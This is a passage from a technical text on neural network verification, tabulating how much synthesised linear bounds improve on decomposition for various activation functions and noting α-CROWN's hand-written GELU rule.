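| ReLU and other functions made of straight pieces | Weak | Simple formulas exist or are easy to derive |
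| Sigmoid and tanh | Weak | Optimised hand-made rules perform about equally well |
| GELU | Moderate | Decomposition is very loose, but one hand-made rule closes most of the gap |
| Swish, Mish and learned functions | Strong | Decomposition is loose, and leading verifiers lack rules for the whole function |
| Products in LSTM cells and attention | Weak | The factors are separate variables, and good planes have simple formulas |
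| SwiGLU | Strong for Swish, weak for the product | Most of the gap can come from the product |
| Softmax and layer normalisation | Weak with present tools | The loss comes from combining many quantities |

These verdicts can change. α-CROWN's handwritten rule for GELU removed most of the advantage synthesis had over decomposition. A handwritten rule for Swish would probably do the same, but no one can write a rule in advance for a function that is learned during training.
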